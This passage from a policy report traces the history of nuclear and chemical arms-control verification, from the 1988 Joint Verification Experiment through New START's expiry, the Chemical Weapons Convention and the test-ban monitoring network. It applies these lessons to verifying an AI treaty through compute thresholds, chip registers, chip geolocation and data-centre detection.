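At their Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to test the competing methods of measuring yield on real explosions. According to the Reagan Library (1988), the first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in September, and scientists from each country measured the yield at the other's site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes this as the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together.

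The Nevada test embarrassed the Americans. Press reports put the CORRTEX readings at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while the news agency TASS said that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, which was under it. American officials insisted that the explosion was below the limit, and they may well have been right, since CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30%. But they had spent years treating similar seismic readings of Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

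The experiment mainly gave analysts a close-up measurement and distant seismic readings of the same explosion at Semipalatinsk, which they could use to correct their formula. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that on-site measurements, together with better knowledge of Soviet geology, had lowered American estimates of current and past Soviet tests.

Private scientists had made some of this easier. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. This showed, two years before the official experiment, that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments there. Joint US–Chinese work on AI verification could start the same way, with researchers testing a method on a computing cluster that neither government considers secret.

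On 1 June 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed new verification protocols to both treaties. Each side could now measure on site the yield of any weapons test the other planned above 50 kilotons, and could send inspectors to examine the test site and its geology for any planned above 35 kilotons.

Both figures are deliberately far below the legal limit. A government can weaken the seismic signal of a large bomb by exploding it in a huge cavity. Without on-site inspections, a government hiding a 300-kiloton test would only need to make it look like a 150-kiloton one. With inspections starting at 35 kilotons, it would have to make the test look about nine times smaller. The Senate committee estimated that digging such a cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. For the same reason, an AI treaty could require inspections of training runs well below the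 size it prohibits.

The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990, and they entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so a good verification system took effect just after one of the two countries had stopped testing. Both governments had kept roughly to the limit while they waited for the protocols, but the wait left them without on-site measurements for almost the whole period in which they could have used them.

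### The missile treaties

In December 1987, while the nuclear test limits still lacked their protocols, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with its protocols already complete. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and it entered into force less than six months later, after a Senate vote of 93 to 5. Verification took much less time to negotiate than it had for the test limits, where it had seemed to require endless study. Gorbachev had by then dropped the old Soviet objection to foreign inspectors, and both leaders wanted the agreement.

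Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with numbers and locations. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the figures, then watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors could also return to listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

One Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, was harder to verify because it assembled a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. The treaty let American inspectors live beside the plant and check what left through its gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors did not need to see how the factory worked to tell whether a banned missile was leaving it.

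The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, limited each side's long-range forces to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. It provided for about a dozen kinds of inspection and required each side to share the data that missiles transmit during test flights. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union broke up. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine then had to join the treaty through a further protocol, which delayed its entry into force until December 1994 even though its inspection rules were already complete.

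In 2002 Presidents Bush and Putin signed a short treaty cutting deployed warheads further. It had no inspection rules of its own, and the two governments relied on START I for information. When START I expired in December 2009, inspections stopped for more than a year.

New START restored them in 2011. It allowed 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two sides exchanged full data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identifying number, and notified each other when they moved or destroyed one. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites such as storage depots.

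At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to examine. The host opened that missile's nose section with the warheads under covers, so inspectors could count the covered objects without learning how the warheads were built. A count that did not match revealed a false declaration. Since the host did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would pick, it had a reason to declare all of them correctly.

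A bilateral commission handled disputes and could change inspection procedures without a new ratification, as long as the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or duties. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had been uneasy about a similar power in 1990, when it noted that the commission for the threshold treaty could alter rules on inspectors' equipment and escorts. The committee wanted a condition that would send changes to essential provisions back to the Senate. An AI treaty would likewise have to specify which technical changes an inspectorate or a commission could make alone.

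### How the inspections ended

| Treaty | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied |
| START I | 1994–2009 | It expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired, three years after Russia suspended its participation |

Inspections under the intermediate-range treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014, the United States used its own intelligence to accuse Russia of a violation, but it had no right to send inspectors to settle the matter. Because the ban was permanent but the inspections were temporary, Russia had the chance to develop a missile after inspections ended.

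The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), although both sides said they still observed the treaty's limits.

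Each country could check the other's compliance only with its own satellites and other intelligence. According to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said that the United States could tell in this way whether Russia was breaking its promises. The report also noted that Washington had never accused Russia of exceeding the limits. Satellite images are fairly good for counting silos and submarines, but they don't show how many warheads are on a missile, so confidence that the warhead limit was being kept probably fell with each year without inspections.

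New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, reported that when Trump's spokeswoman was asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep observing the treaty, she answered, "Not to my knowledge". Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were holding no talks on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals.

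The United States and Russia now have no agreed limit on the size of their nuclear arsenals, and neither may inspect the other's forces. They still have their satellites, a 1988 agreement to announce launches of long-range missiles, and the test treaties of 1963, 1974 and 1976. On the day New START expired, they agreed to restore a high-level communication channel between their armed forces.

### Why the rivals let inspectors in

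Inspectors can count missiles, launchers and bombers. Arms control scholars cited by War on the Rocks note that missile silos are also large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian buildings. An inspector who confirms that a silo is empty learns little else of value. Warheads are smaller and more secret, and inspectors counted them only while the warheads were covered.

The two governments had been counting each other's missiles by satellite for more than two decades when the first inspectors arrived in 1988. In their 1972 agreements on strategic arms, they had promised not to interfere with these satellites and set up a commission to discuss doubts about compliance. Each side therefore had its own estimates to compare with the other's lists, and inspectors could concentrate on what the satellites could not see.

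Access was also reciprocal, which made each government more careful about what it asked for. During the intermediate-range talks, the United States demanded the right to inspect almost any suspicious site at short notice. When the Soviet Union signaled that it might agree, American officials worried about Soviet inspectors in their weapons plants and secret facilities, and they settled for visits to listed sites. Reciprocity kept the system working as long as both governments wanted it to. After Russia withheld its data in 2023, the United States began withholding its own.

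For AI, the United States and China could count advanced chips, but the same chips may run a permitted commercial service one day and a prohibited training run the next. Inspectors would therefore also have to work out how the chips had been used, which missile inspectors never had to do for missiles. Each country can already look for the other's large data centres from space, but neither has decades of practice in checking the resulting estimates against the other's declarations.

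## The chemical weapons and nuclear test bans: verification inside the treaty

Chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with a similar problem since 1997. They have to work out whether a factory that makes an ingredient for ink is also supplying a mustard gas plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes the rules for checking such factories, so a state that ratifies the ban also accepts inspections. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests includes equally thorough checks. The chemical weapons ban now has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The test ban has never entered into force, although its monitoring stations have been recording explosions for more than twenty years.

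### A short ban and a long annex

The ban itself fills less than a page of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspecting body that the treaty created. Article I forbids parties to ever develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Article II defines these weapons by purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, so a government can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison.

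Inspectors cannot see a government's intentions, so the drafters gave them lists and quantities to check. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that one annex sorts the most worrying chemicals into three "schedules" by toxicity, past use in war and commercial value. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a state may have no more than one tonne of them in total for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 consists mostly of weapon ingredients, called precursors, that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

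The Verification Annex is about 100 pages long and sets the reporting thresholds, notice periods and inspectors' rights. A third annex protects confidential information.

OPCW has an annual conference of all the parties, an Executive Council of 41 of them, and a permanent staff in The Hague. The staff includes about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which proposes an AI inspectorate partly modelled on OPCW. If the conference or the council cannot reach consensus, it can decide most matters by a two-thirds vote. The parties to the biological weapons ban cannot do this in their talks on verification.

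### One factory

Suppose a company makes 400 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. Manufacturers use this chemical in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, so the treaty lists it in Schedule 2. The table gives the main thresholds for ordinary industry.

| What the plant makes | The state declares it above | Routine inspections above | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
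| Schedule 2 precursors | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The company sends its figures to its government, which declares the plant to OPCW. The declaration gives the plant's address and capacity, the amount it made, and what the buyers use the chemical for. The government must also tell OPCW next year's planned production 60 days before the year begins. If the company later decides to make more, the government must report the change at least five days in advance. Every government separately reports its national imports and exports of the chemical by country, so OPCW's staff can compare the exporting country's figures with the importing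 country's.

The first inspection of a newly declared plant must take place within a year. Inspectors mainly check whether the plant is making any Schedule 1 chemical, whether its output matches the declaration, and whether any thiodiglycol has gone to a forbidden use. They follow the production line from the storage tanks through the pipes to the waste treatment, look at the reaction vessels from the outside, read the company's records and take samples. Afterwards the government and the OPCW normally conclude a facility agreement, which settles the details of later visits. The plant can receive at most two routine inspections a year.

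Suppose the inspectors ask about a locked building next door, where the company is developing a new drug. If the facility agreement does not settle the matter, the rules of managed access apply. The host negotiates what the inspectors may see and can protect anything unrelated to chemical weapons. It may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, and limit the analysis of a sample to checking for chemicals on the lists, which keeps the recipe for the drug secret. If the company refuses full access, the government must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way, for example by letting them look in from the doorway. An AI inspectorate could use similarly limited tests to check whether a training run had passed the limit without revealing the training method.

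The confidentiality annex also sets rules for inspectors. They may not record incidental information unrelated to compliance, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The director-general can discipline an inspector who leaks a secret and, in a serious case, waive that person's immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW is not liable for the damage, so a company that loses a valuable secret might never recover its losses.

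Inspections are less frequent for the last two groups in the table. Each country's yearly limit for both groups together is three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites receives at most eight inspections. One with 1,000 sites receives at most 20, so a site there would be inspected, on average, at most once every 50 years. This is a weakness, because a government that wanted to make an unlisted poison might well use such a plant. OPCW has responded by concentrating on these plants. It planned 200 industry inspections a year in 2024 and 2025, 130 of them for the "other" group.

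### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only the sites a government declares. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The Executive Council can stop a request it finds frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours. This is a strong form of the "red light" rule. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection and has no vote on the request.

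The inspected state may receive only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, but it can then dispute the boundaries of the site and need not let them inside until 108 hours after their arrival. Up to five days can therefore pass between the notice and the first look inside. In the meantime, the state must record every vehicle that leaves, and once the inspectors reach the perimeter they can examine departing trucks, though not people or their private cars. Evidence of a chemical weapons factory is hard to remove in five days, but an AI developer could delete a model in minutes or send an employee home with a copy on a portable drive.

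No party has requested a challenge inspection in the convention's almost thirty years. In its first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. Britain did not ask for one in Russia after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use this right when the suspect has a great power as a patron. This fits Syria, which Russia protected, but Iran had no such patron in the 1990s, so there are probably other reasons too. The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its spies. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it. The accuser might also have to pay for the inspection if the council decides that it abused the right.

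Governments also have less confrontational options. The OPCW's director-general can open an investigation into serious allegations of chemical weapons use, and a team can leave in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. But an OPCW team was already on its way to Douma, the site of the latest attack. It needed a week to get in because the Syrian government and Russian forces controlled access, and a challenge inspection team would have faced the same restrictions.

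The Arms Control Association (2021) wants governments to set a precedent by requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The longer they wait, the more hostile a first request will look. New START avoided this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that it could use without accusing the other. An AI treaty could set a similar quota for short-notice inspections.

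### Adding Novichok to the list

The drafters made the main treaty hard to change but its lists fairly easy to update. An amendment to an article fails if any party votes against it at the amendment conference. If none does, every state that voted for it must still ratify it. For a technical change to an annex, the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change binds all parties 180 days after the director-general announces it. This takes about a year. If any party objects, the next annual conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The rules on challenge inspections are outside this procedure, so the parties cannot weaken them by calling a change technical.

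After the Salisbury attack, the parties used this procedure to add weapons to the schedules for the first time. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret during the Cold War. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of these agents to Schedule 1 in October 2018. The Executive Council agreed in January 2019, but Russia objected and proposed its own list, so the conference had to decide. In November 2019 the parties adopted both proposals by consensus, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

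Using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal even before these agents were listed, because Article I covers any poison. Listing them added the duty to declare them and accept inspections. An AI treaty could likewise combine a general ban that already covers new methods with a list of declarable activities that officials update. Taking twenty months to update the list would be far too slow, because developers can release several generations of models in that time.

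### What the inspectors achieved

The convention gave states ten years from its entry into force, until April 2007, to destroy their chemical weapons, and allowed an extension of up to five years. Several large possessors needed longer. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the last date the treaty permitted. By then, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors monitored the work on site and with instruments. The delays mattered less than they might have because everyone could see the stocks shrinking and the inspectors could check how much was left.

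Japan still has to remove chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. The Chinese delegation complained in November 2026 that Japan had missed the deadline four times, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

Syria is the worst case. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which OPCW removed and destroyed with help from several navies. But Syrian forces kept using chlorine and sarin. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations team that identified the attackers. The parties then voted, over Russian objections, to give this task to OPCW. In 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian government for attacks in March 2017.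 According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a party of breaking the ban on use.

The parties punished Syria mildly and late, suspending its vote and some other rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks. The treaty also allows the parties to recommend joint measures against a violator or refer it to the Security Council, but Russia could block any action there.

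The OPCW had doubted for years that Syria's declaration was complete, and events after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 confirmed its doubts. The new government handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that inspectors had never been able to enter. In May 2026 inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The parties have since restored Syria's rights, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. As in Iraq, inspectors could remove what the government had admitted to, but could find the rest only after circumstances changed.

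Britain now calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, it accuses Russian agents of carrying out the Salisbury attack, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and Russian troops of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine. Russia denies these charges. The convention has done best at verifying large declared stocks and ordinary factories, but it is much weaker against a powerful state with a small hidden supply.

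### Twenty years of talks

Negotiations on the chemical weapons treaty ran from 1972 to 1992, according to a note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, and it entered into force in April 1997. The Soviet Union refused compulsory inspections on demand for most of the talks. It accepted them in principle in 1987, when it was also accepting inspectors under the missile treaty. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the American plan to keep some chemical weapons until every state capable of making them had joined. The negotiators then finished within about a year.

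Chemical weapons were already partly regulated during those twenty years. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use, and the biological weapons ban obliged its parties to keep negotiating on chemical ones. Iraq still used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and those attacks persuaded other governments that they needed a stronger treaty.

Governments used some of the negotiating time to develop and test verification methods. Finland developed ways of identifying traces of chemical weapons and in 1991 sent the negotiators a training course on them, according to a report by the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the talks took place. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants, and Britain also practised challenge inspections at military sites. The trials let officials who had feared for their secrets test ways of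 protecting them before any foreign inspector arrived. The chemical industry took part and came to support the treaty. Companies had a further reason to want their governments to join, because the final text barred parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties from three years after entry into force.

The drafters also planned for the period between signature and entry into force. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) included a text setting up a preparatory commission, a temporary body in which the signatories prepare an organisation before the treaty takes effect. The commission began work in February 1993, a month after the first signatures. Over the next four years its staff trained inspectors, chose equipment, and drafted manuals and a model facility agreement for the first conference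 of the parties to approve. The first inspections took place within weeks of the treaty's entry into force.

### A test ban that 44 states must ratify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had a similar plan, but its preparatory commission is still working. Article I forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Unlike the 1974 treaty, it sets no yield below which tests are legal. States ratify the treaty together with a protocol, whose three parts cover the monitoring network, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

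The test ban treaty's weak point is Article XIV, under which it takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the Conference on Disarmament with nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and Britain wanted a rule that would bring in India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India refused to accept its signature as a condition, and in August 1996 it blocked consensus in Geneva. Supporters avoided India's veto by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority on 10 September. But India is one of the 44 states, so the treaty still cannot take effect unless India ratifies it.

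The nuclear test ban treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing.

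The test ban treaty keeps gaining support. Tonga signed and ratified it in July 2026, bringing the total to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). This does not bring entry into force closer, because Tonga is not one of the countries that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect. North Korea is, so the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century can keep the ban from binding anyone. Supporters of the treaty hold regular conferences to press for ratification, but these cannot waive the requirement. In a 2025 declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they regretted the lack of progress "for many years".

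### The network that runs anyway

In November 1996, the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna and funded it to build the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The system is planned to have 337 facilities worldwide. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, underwater microphones listen for explosions at sea, and infrasound sensors pick up very low sounds in the atmosphere. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. Analysts in Vienna combine the data and send the results to the signatories. Most of the network now works, though in August 2026 the European Union was still asking for its completion and for countries in arrears to pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*.

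Six North Korean nuclear explosions have tested the monitoring network. The first, in October 2006, was small, and only part of the network was running, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it at a magnitude of about 4.1. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site. The last and largest, in September 2017, measured about 6.1. By the formula for Semipalatinsk, these magnitudes correspond to yields of roughly 0.3 and 158 kilotons, but the true yields may differ a good deal because the rock is different.

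The radioactive evidence was less dependable. After the second test, in 2009, the network found no xenon. After the third, in February 2013, a Japanese station detected some, but only 55 days later. Deep tunnels can hold the gas in, so seismic data may establish that there was an explosion but not that it was nuclear. North Korea announced its tests, which left little doubt. For cases where a country denies testing, the treaty provides for on-site inspections, in which a team searches up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive traces and other signs. An inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council (a "green light" rule) and can take place only once the treaty is in force.

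That gap has become important. Since 2019 the US State Department has voiced concern about Russian and Chinese activities at their test sites, and in late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing, which they deny. He also said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis", according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Robert Floyd, who heads the commission's staff, told reporters that the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear weapons explosion anywhere. But a test with a yield of a few tonnes or less, in a well-built chamber, might produce a signal too weak to identify. Inspectors could help establish whether such a test took place, but nobody has the right to send them.

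Cooperation with the network is also voluntary until the treaty enters into force. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian naval test site released radiation, several Russian stations temporarily stopped sending data. In response to complaints, a Russian deputy foreign minister said that each country could decide whether to share the data.

Even so, there have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before, according to AP. The treaty is only partly responsible, since Russia and the United States had stopped testing before it existed. But the monitoring network would very likely detect ordinary testing if a country resumed it, so each government that refrains from testing has better evidence that the others are refraining too.

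### Sixty-five ratifications or forty-four names

Both treaties contained full verification rules when governments signed them. The chemical weapons treaty could take effect once any 65 states had ratified it. When the 65th state ratified in October 1996, neither the United States nor Russia had done so, although they owned nearly all the world's declared chemical weapons. The 65th ratification set a date for the treaty to take effect, which put pressure on the US Senate. If the Senate did nothing, American officials would have no seat on the first council and no part in the early decisions about inspections, and American companies would later lose some of their trade. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect, and Russia ratified it in November 1997. The test ban cannot take effect until every state on a specified list ratifies it, so a listed state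 loses nothing by waiting.

Under the chemical treaty's rule for entry into force, the test ban would have taken effect in about 2001, and its inspectors could have visited any party. But it would not have bound the United States, China or North Korea, and Russia might have left. The supporters of the list had a point when they argued that a test ban would achieve little without the countries likely to test.

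Chemical weapons inspectors have worked in ordinary factories for decades, so rival governments can accept checks on an industry whose products are mostly harmless. But no AI treaty would do much good if it took effect without both the United States and China. Requiring those two to ratify would be safer than requiring 44 named countries, as the test ban does, because each would be waiting for only one other country. The treaty could avoid naming anyone by requiring ratification by countries that together hold two-thirds of the world's computing power, similar to the rule for CFCs. That would still give the United States a veto if American companies held more than a third of that power, as they probably do. Under either rule, a preparatory commission could begin testing inspection methods and training staff as soon as governments signed.

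## What verification of compute and models would have to check

A preparatory commission would have to decide what AI inspectors should measure before it could train them. Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. Checking how a company used its chips requires equipment that engineers are still testing, and nobody has a reliable way to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

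### The arithmetic of a threshold

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations in a whole training run:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the developer achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, they together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

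A run of 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 of these chips also takes 29 days, because it uses a hundredth of the operations and a hundredth of the chips. On all 100,000 chips it would take about seven hours. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would therefore have to cover fairly small sites, and a company with a large site could exceed the threshold overnight, between inspections.

Inspectors who know only the number of chips and the running time cannot calculate the size of a run exactly, because they do not know the utilisation. At 100% utilisation, the 100,000 chips would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 29 days, so a company that truthfully reports 10²⁶ could appear to have broken a limit of 2 × 10²⁶. Legal Soviet nuclear tests similarly looked too large under the wrong formula. Negotiators would also have to define an operation, because an H100 works about twice as fast with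 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

### Why the threshold would have to fall

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of accuracy at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

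The table applies these rates to a model that today takes 100,000 chips 29 days to train, with the chip type and training time held constant.

| Compute needed halves every | Chips needed after three years | Chips needed after five years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 680 | 24 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 4,400 | 550 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 16,800 | 5,100 | 47 months |

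These figures are only a rough guide. Epoch AI's data ended in 2023 and measures how well models predict text, which is not the same as how well they could help someone build a weapon. Developers also improve finished models by training them further and by giving them more time to reason, and the extra reasoning time adds nothing to the training total. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a number written into a treaty's main text would be badly out of date within five years.

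Even an annex that the parties can change without ratifying again might be updated too slowly. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months to list the Novichok agents. At the middle rate, the compute needed for a given model would fall by more than 80% in that time. A treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically every year unless the parties voted to keep it.

A lower threshold is harder to enforce, however. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that draft agreements set the strict limit anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and examines when each checking method stops working as the threshold falls. The search for hidden data centres fails first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres hold up fairly well.

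### Counting chips

Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, already uses on-site inspections. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such inspections as highly effective but too costly for routine use.

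Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips are missing or fake, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the site should have 10,000 chips or 100,000. But 1% of 100,000 chips is 1,000, enough for the 10²⁴ run above, so a low threshold would require larger samples. Inspectors also have to check that the machines work. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and showing inspectors dummy servers in their place.

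A count is also of limited use unless inspectors know how many chips should be there. No international register of chips exists yet, but governments could set one up for new chips fairly easily, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three firms supply the high-speed memory they need. Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, which is enough for ten clusters the size of the one in the example.

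Chips can also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Researchers have a rudimentary prototype working on the H100, and Nvidia is developing a version for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a small sum for the chip industry. However, an operator might find ways to falsify the delay, and the method doesn't work on chips still in a warehouse. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

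Avellar and Grunewald also propose picking chips at random by serial number and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to hand them over. A company that had sold its chips abroad would struggle to produce them in time.

### Finding data centres

Satellite images are enough today to find large data centres that nobody has tried to hide. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs large cooling equipment that would look odd on an ordinary building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

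These limits apply to sites that are not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think other countries could not rule out a hidden government data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. By the formula above, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months.

Electricity records would help inspectors find data centres. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utilities already have these records, but only the local government can make them share the records with foreign inspectors. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide range from 335 to 1,325, which is few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Inspectors would also have to rule out other steady users of power, such as cryptocurrency mines. The United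 States alone has 137 known mines, some larger than most data centres. A site that draws only 100 kilowatts, the load of about a hundred chips, can't be distinguished from millions of ordinary businesses.

A treaty could also forbid its parties from interfering with each other's satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses in past arms control agreements, all in treaties between two countries.

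### Proving what the chips did

Once inspectors have found a data centre and counted its chips, they still have to establish what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking that the company has described its declared work truthfully and checking that the chips did no undeclared work.

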